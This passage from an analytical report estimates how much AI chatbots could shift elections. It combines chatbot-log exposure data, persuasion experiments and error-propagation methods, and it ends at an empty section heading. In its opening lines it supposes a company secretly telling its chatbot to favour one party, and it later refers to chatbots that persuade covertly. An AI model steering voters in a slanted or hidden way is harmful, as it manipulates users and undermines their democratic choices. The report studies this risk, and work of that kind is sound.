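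A chatbot can also persuade by selecting information in a slanted way, so which log figure belongs in the chain depends on the kind of persuasion the analyst has in mind. If a company secretly told its chatbot to favour one party, the chatbot could do so in any conversation that touched on politics, and 5.75% is a sensible starting point. If the worry is that a chatbot leans one way when voters ask it to choose for them, the relevant figure is 0.01%. The first figure is 575 times the second. Neither applies to a campaign that runs its own chatbot, because the campaign has to recruit people, as Chen and colleagues did.

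National averages also hide differences between contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters usually know little about these contests and hear little about them elsewhere. A single exposure figure for the whole midterms would probably be too high for a famous Senate race and too low for a county judgeship.

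Chatbot logs don't cover people who read AI-written material without using a chatbot. Five conversations in the September sample, about 0.002%, contained requests that broke Anthropic's election-integrity rules, but a single conversation of this kind could produce posts that thousands of people read. Measuring exposure to AI-written posts and adverts therefore requires view counts from the platforms that show them.

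### What companies could release

The most valuable missing number is the share of users who had at least one election conversation in a given week or month. A company could publish that share to replace the range of 0.5% to 14% with a measurement, and add the shares who had at least two, five and ten to show how concentrated the conversations were. Daily figures for the last few weeks before an election would show the surge. Companies would also need to agree on what counts as political and publish their classifiers' error rates on random samples.

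Counts of user requests would still leave out the chatbot's replies. Zu classified only the users' messages, which suits a study of what people want from chatbots but can't show whether they received persuasion. Measuring exposure as the chain defines it requires classifying the replies and reporting how many users received an argument for one side.

Publishing user counts raises fewer privacy concerns than releasing transcripts. Anthropic already publishes its Economic Index by topic, state and month, and leaves out groups so small that their users could be identified. It could publish user counts under the same rule. Combining counts from several companies would be harder, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude would be counted twice.

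Researchers could also repeat Eady and colleagues' design without waiting for the companies, by asking survey respondents to share their chat histories. This would show how many people who say they use AI to learn about candidates actually do, and what answers they received. People willing to share their chats may differ from other users, so the results would still need to be checked against the companies' totals.

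## Controlled experiments: how large the effect is and how long it lasts

Estimating how far chatbots shift a population's views on elections requires knowing both how many people discuss elections with them and how much those conversations change their minds. Survey experiments estimate the effect on people who have these conversations, and follow-up surveys weeks or months later estimate how long it lasts. The samples are large enough that sampling error is a fairly minor problem. A bigger problem is that the effect varies greatly across issues, models and survey questions.

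### The main experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with policy statements from 0 to 100. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved average agreement by 8.3 points, and those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Participants who only read a 200-word message from the AI moved about two thirds as far as those who talked with it, and this smaller effect is the more useful comparison for AI-written posts and adverts.

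*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), studied candidates instead of policies, in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 0–100 scale before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one of them. A smaller experiment tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

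The three election experiments compared people whose chatbot argued for one candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the other. The measured gap therefore combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, and the effect of one chatbot compared with no persuasion is smaller, perhaps half as large. In the American experiment, the two groups ended up 3.1 points apart in their intention to vote for Kamala Harris, while the pro-Harris chatbot alone raised that intention by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it. An analyst who uses the gap to model a single campaign will overstate that campaign's impact.

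In 2026 Chen and colleagues published a comparison of seven newer models, based on 19,145 Americans and two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They compared each chatbot with a placebo and measured the share of people who supported the policy, but only immediately after the conversation.

Two further projects from 2026 measured behaviour as well as opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert human persuaders, gave some participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children.

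| Experiment | What it measured | Effect in percentage points (95% interval, where available) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Average agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 8.3 with a basic prompt, 10.6 with an information prompt |
| Lin and colleagues, United States (2,306 people) | Preference between two candidates, 0–100; gap between opposing chatbots | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
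| Lin and colleagues, Canada (1,530) | Same | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland (2,118) | Same | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts (193 people without extreme views) | Support for a ballot measure, 0–100; gap between opposing chatbots | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition | Share who support the policy | 20.3 (18.5 to 22.1) |
| Chen and colleagues, minimum wage | Share who oppose or do not support the policy | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.0) |
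| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Share who signed a petition | 12.8 in one study, 19.7 in another |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Average agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 13.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Share of a £1 bonus donated | 21.3 (16.6 to 26.0) |

These intervals extend about one to six points to either side of the estimates, which range from 2.9 to 22.7. The estimates vary partly because the experiments measured different outcomes, but much of the variation remains when the outcome is the same. The American and Canadian experiments used the same kind of scale and a similar procedure, yet their results differ by more than five standard errors. One plausible reason is that few Americans still had an open mind about Donald Trump by 2024.

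### Outcomes that do not convert into one another

There is no fixed rate for converting points of agreement into votes, signatures or pounds. Even two questions about the same election can produce different estimates. In Poland, the chatbot that argued for Karol Nawrocki raised the share of people intending to vote for him in the first round by 6.3 points, compared with the opposing chatbot. When the researchers asked the same people about a run-off between the two leading candidates, the difference was 13.3 points. The intervals overlap (2.2 to 10.3 and 8.1 to 18.4), but an analyst who used one result to predict the other could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

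Opinion and behaviour diverged more in the petition experiments. Chatbots that gave people information about the issue were among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign it. They raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chain that ends in a behaviour such as voting may therefore need separate conditional effects for existing supporters and everyone else.

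There is weaker evidence that effects on opinions and effects on actions are entirely unrelated. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18, but with only eight points its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Across the 15 conditions of the other study, the correlation was 0.05, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.55. A moderate relationship could therefore exist, but an analyst can't assume a strong one and convert opinion changes into actions at a fixed rate.

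The effect on donations varies widely between experiments, even when they use the same measure. In the petition project, chatbots raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus on offer, compared with 21.3% in the Save the Children experiment. The petition chatbots were trying to get signatures for a range of political organisations, while the Save the Children chatbot was raising money for a famous charity and was prompted to explain what each donation would achieve.

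### Issues, models and prompts

Chen and colleagues ran a second study in which the chatbot argued against whatever position the participant already held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of the two policies towards support by 26.2 points on average, and moved supporters towards opposition by 11.8. For Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four models in this study, the shifts were 16.9 and 7.9 points. The direction of the argument made more difference than the choice between the best model and the worst. Opponents and supporters are different people, so it is not clear whether liberal arguments are easier to make or conservatives on Prolific are easier to move.

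The effect also depends on the model, and it can change between versions with the same name. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, even though the researchers believed the two models were the same size. They attribute the difference to how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training. An estimate based on last year's version of a chatbot may therefore be off by a third for the current one.

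The same instruction can make one model more persuasive and another less persuasive. Telling chatbots to rely on facts was the best of eight strategies in that project, but when Chen and colleagues gave the instruction to GPT-5, its effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3. Facts do seem to matter, because when Lin and colleagues told chatbots to avoid them, the effect fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

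The form of the conversation also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of their chatbots to messages of about 50 words, sent after a 90-second delay, to match what human debaters could type. This reduced the effect by 4.2 points, from nearly 14 to a little under 10. The effect of a campaign that talks to voters by text message would probably be closer to the lower figure.

### Why a new setting needs a wider interval

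Measuring the height of a thousand people gives a very precise average, but the next person measured may still be ten centimetres taller or shorter. Similarly, experiments can give a precise average effect even though the effect in a new setting may differ from it. An analyst estimating the effect of a chatbot in next year's referendum therefore needs the range for one new setting rather than the range for the average of past settings.

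Meta-analysts, who combine the results of many studies, calculate both. If SE is the standard error of the average effect and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects from one setting to another, then

confidence interval for the average = mean ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval for a new setting = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t is slightly above 1.96 when there are many estimates and much larger when there are few, since a handful of settings gives only a rough estimate of τ. Adding studies shrinks SE towards zero but doesn't shrink τ, so the prediction interval never becomes narrower than the real variation between settings.

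*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates of how much more persuasive AI is than humans, from seven papers with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The paper attributes about 76% of the variation between the estimates to real differences rather than sampling error. It does not report a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would be expected to fall, but its figures allow a rough calculation. The confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.036. If the 12 estimates carried equal weight, the standard deviation of the true effects (τ) would be about 0.11. With t = 2.23, the prediction interval would then run from about −0.23 to 0.28, three and a half times the width of the confidence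 interval.

Later results show why the confidence interval should not be used as a forecast. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the confidence interval for AI's advantage over humans extends up to 2.8 points, and the prediction interval up to about 8. Hackenburg and colleagues found advantages of 4.6 points over elite debaters, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary people. All three are above the confidence interval. The prediction interval includes the first two, and the third is close to its upper limit. But the prediction interval is based on older models, some as old as GPT-3, so a reader in 2025 would have had good reason to centre their forecast higher as well.

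Hölbling and colleagues compare AI with humans, so their average can't serve as the conditional effect in a chain. The average from Chen and colleagues' second study can, but it has the same problem in a more severe form. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average effect across both issues and both directions was 18.7 points, with a standard error of 5.1. With thousands of participants, the standard error would be much smaller if the chatbot worked equally well on both issues and in both directions. For immigration alone, the standard error was 12.1 points, which implies that the effects in the two directions were about 24 points apart, at roughly 31 and 7.

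The four combinations of issue and direction therefore have a standard deviation (τ) of about 10 points. The confidence interval for their average runs from 9 to 29. A prediction interval for a fifth combination would run from about −3 to 41 even if τ were exactly 10, and from −29 to 67 with the proper multiplier for four estimates (4.3). That last range is too wide to use, so the sensible remedy is to estimate τ from more issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the best source for this because it covers 707 issues, although its participants were all British.

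A prediction interval also assumes that the new setting is as similar to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. A real campaign differs from every experiment in the table in ways that τ doesn't capture, so the chain must still include a lab-to-field ratio.

### How much of the effect remains

Researchers who followed up with participants after about a month found that a little over a third of the effect remained. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the share was 36% in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Lin and colleagues estimated 34% in the American election experiment, more than a month after the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained after five to ten months. They could not detect any effect on donations after four and a half months, although the immediate effect had been large.

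These percentages hide different methods. The simplest is to compare the randomly assigned groups again at follow-up and divide the new gap by the old one. This is reliable but imprecise, because the effect has shrunk, and so has the sample. Lin and colleagues instead looked at individuals and fitted the equation

(follow-up − before) = a + b × (after − before) + c × before

where each word stands for a participant's answer at that time. If everyone kept the whole of their immediate change, b would be 1, and if the changes left no trace it would be 0. They estimated b at 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. In their simulations this method detected lasting effects 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the simple comparison of groups.

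The extra precision depends on assuming that the chatbot caused every change between the first answer and the second, as it did in the simulated data. Real people also change their answers because they have spent eight minutes thinking about an election, or because they read the scale differently the second time. The coefficient b then describes how long all these changes last, and the part that the chatbot caused could fade faster or more slowly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that outside influences are unlikely to produce such a pattern because the first two answers were so close together in time.

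The simple comparison gives a similar share, 26%, but it is not distinguishable from zero. Its results for vote intentions are erratic. More than a month later, the gap in intentions to vote for Harris was 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.5), almost the same as immediately after the conversation, while the gap in intentions to vote for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.6). The individual method gives persistence of 50% for Harris and 63% for Trump. Because the simple comparison is so noisy, 23% to 44% is too narrow a range for persistence in this experiment.

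Dropout is another source of error, since about 16% of the American participants did not answer the follow-up survey. Lin and colleagues found that people who had talked with the two chatbots were about equally likely to return, which makes the comparison between those who returned more reliable. But the people who left may have kept less of their change than those who stayed. When Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had gone back to their original view, b fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

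More people drop out over longer periods. At follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 (69%) of the roughly 4,050 people whose opinions they had measured. AI's advantage over human persuaders remained when they checked for uneven dropout. If the missing 31% had lost the whole effect, the share of the effect remaining across all participants would be about 10% instead of 14%. That assumption is pessimistic, but it gives a useful lower value for a chain, because people who answer every survey may also be the ones who remember the conversation best.

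### Extrapolating to another date

Elections seldom fall exactly five weeks after a conversation, so the analyst has to draw a curve through the measurements. The fall from 13 points to 5 over five weeks that Chen and colleagues used in their 2025 costing is a good test case. If the effect halves at regular intervals, the half-life is

35 × ln 2 / ln(13/5) ≈ 25 days

and the effect after t days is 13 × (1/2)^(t/25). After six months, about 0.1 points remain. But the same two measurements also fit an effect that dropped quickly to 5 points in the first few weeks and then stayed there, in which case 5 points remain after six months. The two answers differ by a factor of about 50, and no increase in sample size at five weeks would bring them closer together.

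The longer follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues gives an interval of about 3% to 26% for the share of the effect remaining after five to ten months. A half-life of 25 days would leave less than 2% after five months and practically nothing after ten. A plateau at 5 points would leave 38%. Both are outside the interval, which suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The third curve in the table passes through 5 points at five weeks and 14% of the original effect at ten months, with a half-life of about six months between those dates.

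| Assumed curve | Immediately | 5 weeks | 6 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant half-life of 25 days | 13 | 5 | 0.1 | less than 0.01 |
| Fast fading, then a half-life of about six months | 13 | 5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Fast fading to a plateau | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

About 3 points is a reasonable guess for the effect at six months, but it combines an American experiment on immigration with a British one on ten other issues, and the two used different models. Sampling error in the longer follow-up alone gives a range of 1.2 to 4.0 points. A curve through the same two values whose rate of fading slows continuously gives 2.3 points instead of 2.9.

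The choice of survey question also affects the estimated rate of decay. The fall from 13 to 5 leaves 38% of the effect, but in the same study 45% remained on the tuition question alone and 57% on an index of several answers. If the half-life is constant, 57% after five weeks implies a half-life of 43 days. About 5% of the effect would then remain after six months, compared with 0.7% for the 13-to-5 fall, so a 19-point difference at five weeks would become a sevenfold difference.

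All of this matters much less for conversations close to an election. One week after the conversation, 10.7 points of the effect remain if it has a constant half-life of 25 days, and 8.0 remain if it falls quickly to the plateau, with the fading part halving every five days. Follow-up surveys at one and two weeks would show which curve is more accurate in this period. They would probably improve estimates more than another survey at five weeks, because political use of chatbots surges just before the vote.

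### What forced exposure hides

Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* earned their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. This is some evidence that people find arguing with a chatbot tolerable once they have started, but it doesn't show whether people who would start without payment are as easy to persuade as those who wouldn't.

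Participants' beliefs about the chatbot also matter. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real politics. But according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told participants in the American experiment beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained in the debriefing that they had instructed it to persuade. Voters would be less likely to see a campaign's own chatbot as neutral.

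*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which a general warning reduced the change in attitudes and beliefs by 46% (interval 33% to 58%). The reduction was similar across topics. If voters are as wary of a partisan chatbot as participants who had read the warning, an analyst should roughly halve the conditional effect. This adjustment doesn't apply to chatbots that persuade covertly.

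Researchers can measure the effect on people who would choose the content by letting some participants choose. Suppose they divide a sample at random into three groups. The first has a political conversation with a persuasive chatbot, the second has a neutral one about something else, and the third picks between them. People in the third group who pick the neutral chat have the same experience as they would have had in the second group, so any difference between the averages of those groups comes from the people who picked politics. Therefore

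effect on choosers = (average with free choice − average with the neutral chat) / share who choose politics

If 20% choose politics and the free-choice group averages 0.8 points higher than the neutral group, the effect on choosers is 4 points. If the group that had to talk politics averages 10 points higher than the neutral group, the effect on everyone else must be 11.5 points, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 11.5 = 10. An ordinary forced-exposure experiment would measure only the 10-point average. Multiplying that by the 20% who choose such conversations would give a population impact of 2 points, two and a half times the actual 0.8.

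Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) developed a fuller version of this design in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*. They ask all participants which option they would prefer before assigning them to groups. This lets researchers estimate the effect separately for people with each preference, even when there are more than two options. Researchers use the free-choice group to measure how often people pick the option they said they would, and calculate how far the estimates could move if stated and real preferences differ.

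*Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) applied the design to partisan news and entertainment programmes, and found that partisan news could polarise both its regular audience and people who would not have chosen to watch it. Forced exposure therefore doesn't always exaggerate the effect on willing audiences, and researchers would have to measure whether it overstates or understates the effect for chatbots.

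Asking about preferences also reduces the number of participants needed. Dividing by 20% in the formula above makes the standard error five times as large, so matching the precision of an ordinary experiment takes 25 times as many people. Comparing only those who said they preferred politics takes about five times as many, provided they mean what they say. The required sample grows steeply when few people are willing to have the conversation. At the 0.9% response to Chen and colleagues' gift-card advert, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 90 people who would have had it of their own accord.

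## How errors combine when factors are multiplied

Most of the factors have wide intervals. Multiplying the factors combines their errors, so the product is usually less certain than any single factor.

### The formula for a product

A factor's relative error is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The standard deviation here describes how far the true value could plausibly be from the estimate. For example, a conditional effect of 10 points with a standard error of 2 points has a relative error of 20%.

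If two factors x and y are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, and the same holds for their squares:

mean(xy) = mean(x) × mean(y)

mean(x²y²) = mean(x²) × mean(y²)

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Dividing a factor's mean square by its squared mean therefore gives 1 + c², where c is the relative error. Dividing the second equation by the square of the first, and repeating the step for each further factor, gives

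1 + c² = (1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + cₙ²)

where c on the left is the relative error of the whole product. The statistician Leo Goodman published the exact variance for two factors in 1960. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969), in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables*, showed that the formula for two factors doesn't require full independence. It is enough that the mean and variance of one factor stay the same whatever the value of the other.

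For two factors, multiplying out the brackets gives c² = c₁² + c₂² + c₁²c₂². When the errors are small, the last term is tiny and can be dropped, so the combined relative error is approximately the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, recommends this approximation to governments for greenhouse gas inventories, which also involve multiplying uncertain factors. According to its 2019 guidelines, the approximation is reasonably accurate when uncertainties are below about 30%. It always understates the error for independent factors, because the dropped term is never negative.

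The simple rule and the exact formula give almost the same sampling error for Chen and colleagues' costing. Their five-week effect of 6.9 points has a standard error of 1.6, or 23%. The count of 55 conversations from their first Meta advert has a relative error of about 13%. Multiplying the response rate by the effect gives 2.6 votes per 10,000 accounts reached, with a relative error of 26.8% by the simple rule and 27.0% by the exact formula. But for four factors with relative errors of 100% each, the simple rule gives 200% and the exact formula gives 387%.

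### Ranges of "times or divided by"

With errors this large, "plus or minus" can give a negative number of people, so it is more natural to express the uncertainty as a multiple, such as "4,000, times or divided by 3". Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, recommend this notation for quantities that result from multiplication. They cite toxicology, where researchers have modelled health risk as a chain of steps, such as how often people come into contact with a substance and what fraction their bodies absorb.

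The calculation uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The variances of independent quantities add when the quantities are added, so the variance of the product's logarithm is the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, and a product of independent lognormal factors is also lognormal. Even if the factors aren't lognormal, the product of many independent factors is approximately lognormal, provided that no single factor dominates. The approximation is rougher with only four or five factors.

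Suppose an analyst knows a factor "to within a factor of k", meaning that its 95% interval runs from the median divided by k to the median times k. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. For independent lognormal factors, the product is then known to within a factor of K, where

(ln K)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + … + (ln kₙ)²

and ln is the natural logarithm. As Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out, a desk calculator is enough for this kind of analysis.

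In the invented example from the start, a population of 10 million contains 4,000 more supporters on election day. If the analyst knows reach exactly and each of the other four factors to within a factor of 3, the four squares add up to 4 × (ln 3)², so ln K is 2 × ln 3 and K is 9. The 95% interval then runs from about 440 to 36,000 people. A factor of 3 is realistic for persistence, since the interval of 3% to 26% from the longest follow-up is about that wide, but it is optimistic for exposure, whose range is nearly thirtyfold.

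Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends gives a factor of 81 instead, or about 50 to 324,000 people. That range is far too wide if the errors are independent, because every factor would have to be at its extreme in the same direction. With independent errors, the chance that the true value is above 324,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

Because the formula adds squares, the most uncertain factor contributes most of the combined uncertainty. Sampling error leaves the estimate of 2.6 votes per 10,000 accounts uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. The experts' answers for the video's lab-to-field ratio ranged from 1% to 60%. Treated as a 95% interval, that range extends a factor of 7.7 either side of its midpoint on a log scale. If the chatbot's ratio is equally uncertain, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 8.3. Surveying millions of people would eliminate the sampling error but reduce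 the combined factor only from 8.3 to 7.7.

Readers also need to know how much probability a "times or divided by" range covers. Limpert and Stahel's basic range covers about two thirds of the distribution, while the ranges here cover 95%. In the invented example, the two-thirds range is 4,000 times or divided by about 3. An analyst who reported that range without its coverage could make the same estimate look three times as precise.

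### Mean or median

The median in this example is 4,000 people, but the mean is about 7,500. Values far above the median pull the mean up, while values below it can't fall under zero. For a lognormal quantity whose logarithm has variance s²,

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

Here s is ln 9 / 1.96, or 1.12, so the mean is 1.9 times the median. The true value has a 71% chance of being below the mean.

This gap sometimes surprises analysts who enter a central estimate for each factor in a simulation and get an average result higher than the product of their estimates. *The Effect Size in Uncertainty Analysis* discusses the same problem in health economics, where analysts often model a treatment's relative risk as lognormal. The average of the simulated values is then always higher than the relative risk the analysts entered.

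A report on AI persuasion should lead with the median and its interval. Most readers will assume the truth is as likely to be above a central figure as below it, which is true only of the median. The mean is also more sensitive to the shape of the distribution's upper tail, about which there is usually little evidence. According to the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, several distributions can fit the same data and still differ radically at the extremes.

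Cost per vote gives another reason to report medians. Suppose the median price of a vote won through Meta is $74, known to within a factor of 9. This is equivalent to a median of 13.5 votes per $1,000. The mean number of votes per $1,000 is 1.9 times as high, at about 25, which implies a price of $39 per vote. But the mean price per vote is also 1.9 times its median, or about $139. An analyst could honestly call either $39 or $139 the average price, although one is 3.5 times the other. The median gives $74 per vote whether it is calculated from dollars per vote or votes per dollar.

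The mean is still the right figure for decisions that depend on total expected harm. If a regulator faces many elections with the same uncertainty, the rare large shifts contribute heavily to the total, and the median would leave out most of that contribution. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) describes how safety analysts for nuclear power plants use means for their main results. A persuasion report meant to inform spending on safeguards should therefore also give the mean and label it.

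### Where the approximation fails

An effect whose interval includes zero can't be lognormal, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, for example, the gap in intentions to vote for Trump was 0.0 points more than a month later, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.6. Its relative error is undefined too, since calculating it means dividing by zero. But Goodman's formula also works in ordinary units:

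variance(xy) = mean(x)² × variance(y) + mean(y)² × variance(x) + variance(x) × variance(y)

Bohrnstedt and Goldberger note that Goodman's results hold even when a mean is zero. If the mean persuasive effect is zero and exposure is 5% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the product has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07 points. A rough 95% interval is −0.14 to 0.14 points.

Discarding the negative half of the effect's distribution so that the logarithm is defined would turn an estimated effect of zero into an average of about 1.1 points. The IPCC generally advises against cutting off the lower tail of a normal distribution because doing so changes the mean.

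The lognormal approximation can also fail at the upper end for shares, which cannot exceed 1. In the invented example persistence is 0.4, and three times that is 1.2. The lognormal distribution gives about a 5% chance that more than the whole initial effect remains, which would require the chatbot's influence to grow after the conversation. Exposure is only 5%, so even three times as much is far below the limit, and the approximation causes no problem there.

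For large shares, the analyst can express the uncertainty in odds, the share divided by one minus the share. Persistence of 0.4 has odds of 2 to 3. Dividing and multiplying those odds by 3 gives a range of 0.18 to 0.67, which stays between 0 and 1. But the log odds of a product are not the sum of the log odds of its factors, so the analyst has to simulate the product. The lab-to-field ratio doesn't need to be capped at 1, because a message could in principle work better in ordinary life than in an experiment.

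The formula also gives the wrong error when an analyst splits one measurement into two factors. Suppose an experiment finds an immediate effect of 10 points with a standard error of 2, and a later effect of 4 points with a standard error of 1, with independent errors. The later effect has a relative error of 25%. Dividing 4 by 10 gives persistence of 0.4, with a relative error of about 32% because both measurements contribute error. Multiplying persistence by the immediate effect gives the same 4 points, but treating the two factors as independent raises the relative error to about 38%.

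The immediate effect cancels out when it is multiplied by persistence, because persistence is the later effect divided by the immediate effect. If the experiment overestimated the immediate effect, its estimate of persistence is too low by the same factor. An analyst who has measured the effect on the date of interest should therefore enter that measurement as a single factor. The IPCC similarly recommends combining strongly correlated inputs to greenhouse gas inventories before applying the basic rules for combining errors.

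### Errors that share a source

Splitting one measurement into several factors exaggerates the uncertainty, but dependence between an analyst's errors more often leads to understating it. If participants recruited through Prolific are more attentive than ordinary voters, experiments on Prolific could overestimate both the conditional effect and its persistence. An analyst who believes that people dislike talking with chatbots may guess low for both exposure and the lab-to-field ratio. If that belief is wrong, both guesses will be wrong in the same direction.

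When the errors of n factors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, and the analyst knows each factor to within a factor of k,

(ln K)² = n × (ln k)² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With four factors and a correlation of 0.3, the last bracket is 1.9, and the factor of 9 becomes about 21. The table shows how the invented example changes as the correlation rises, with the median staying at 4,000 people.

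| Correlation between errors | Product known to within a factor of | 95% interval, people | Mean, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 440 to 36,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 190 to 83,000 | 13,200 |
| 0.6 | 39 | 100 to 158,000 | 23,200 |
| 1 | 81 | 50 to 324,000 | 49,400 |

Multiplying the extremes amounts to assuming that all the errors are perfectly correlated. Few analysts could rule out a modest correlation, such as 0.3, between errors in factors that rest on the same survey panels or on the analyst's own judgement. An analyst who has no idea what the correlation is can use probability bounds, which show the range of answers compatible with any form of dependence.

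Nuclear engineers call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose a plant has two identical valves, and engineers think the chance of a valve failing is either 1% or 3%, with equal probability. The average is 2%, and squaring that gives a 0.04% chance that both fail. But the same figure applies to both valves, so the chance that both fail is either 0.01% or 0.09%, which averages 0.05%. Choi explains that ignoring the correlation leads analysts to underestimate both the mean risk and its uncertainty.

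In practice, correlated errors have often had very little effect on nuclear estimates. Choi attributes this partly to the many ways an accident can begin, only some of which involve correlated components. A persuasion chain, by contrast, is a single product, so an error shared by two of its factors affects the entire estimate.

### Exposure and effect across people

Multiplying averages can give the wrong product even when an analyst knows every average exactly, as in the earlier example of people who follow politics closely. *Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models* (Rai and Krewski, 1998) treats uncertainty about a quantity separately from its variation from person to person.

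Bohrnstedt and Goldberger's derivation includes the relevant identity:

average of (exposure × effect) = average exposure × average effect + covariance

The covariance is negative if the people most likely to be exposed are the hardest to move, and positive if they are the easiest to move. Suppose that 10% of people have a 20% chance of a persuasive conversation, which would move them by 1 point. The other 90% have a 1% chance, and the conversation would move them by 5 points. The average exposure is

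0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

and the average effect is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 points

Multiplying these averages gives a population impact of 0.133 points. The true average is

0.1 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.065 points

The covariance is therefore −0.068 points, and multiplying the averages gives about twice the true impact. A simulation that draws average exposure and average effect at random would also centre on the wrong answer, even if the analyst chose the distributions carefully.

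If the effects are swapped, so that the heavily exposed group moves by 5 points and everyone else by 1, the true average is 0.109 points. Multiplying the averages gives 0.041, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. Zaller's model suggests that interest in politics makes the covariance between exposure and effect negative, but curiosity about AI might make it positive, because curious people may be both more likely to start a conversation and easier to persuade.

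The size of the distortion depends on how much people differ:

true average / product of averages = 1 + r × c(exposure) × c(effect)

where r is the correlation across people and each c is now the standard deviation across people divided by the average. In the first example r is −1, c(exposure) is 1.97 and c(effect) is 0.26, which gives 0.49. Highly concentrated exposure makes even a weak correlation matter. If 1% of people account for 70% of exposures, as with the Russian posts on Twitter, and the other 99% share the rest equally, c(exposure) is about 6.9. A correlation of −0.1 would then reduce the estimate by 18%, even if effects varied no more than in the example.

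The chain allows for all this because it defines the conditional effect as the average among people who were exposed. In the first example that is 0.065 / 0.029, or 2.2 points, and multiplying it by the average exposure gives the right answer. Persistence must likewise be defined as the total change remaining among exposed people divided by their total initial change. If the people who moved furthest also forget fastest, an average of individual persistence rates will be too high. Forced-exposure experiments measure the 4.6-point effect, and analysts use it because they have no estimate of the 2.2-point effect.

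Until someone measures the covariance, an analyst can multiply the chain by a correction factor that has its own interval. If multiplying the averages could be wrong by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the uncertainty in the invented example grows only from a factor of 9 to a factor of 10, because the other errors are already so large. But if the covariance is probably negative, the correction should be centred below 1, and a value of 0.5 would reduce the median from 4,000 people to 2,000. Field experiments that measure the whole chain don't need this correction, at least for the people and setting they cover.

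## Monte Carlo simulation and sensitivity analysis

The formula for combining "times or divided by" ranges works when every factor is roughly lognormal, but several factors in a persuasion chain are not. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't require factors to be lognormal. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is, and sensitivity analysis then measures how much of that uncertainty comes from each factor.

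### Simulating the chatbot campaign

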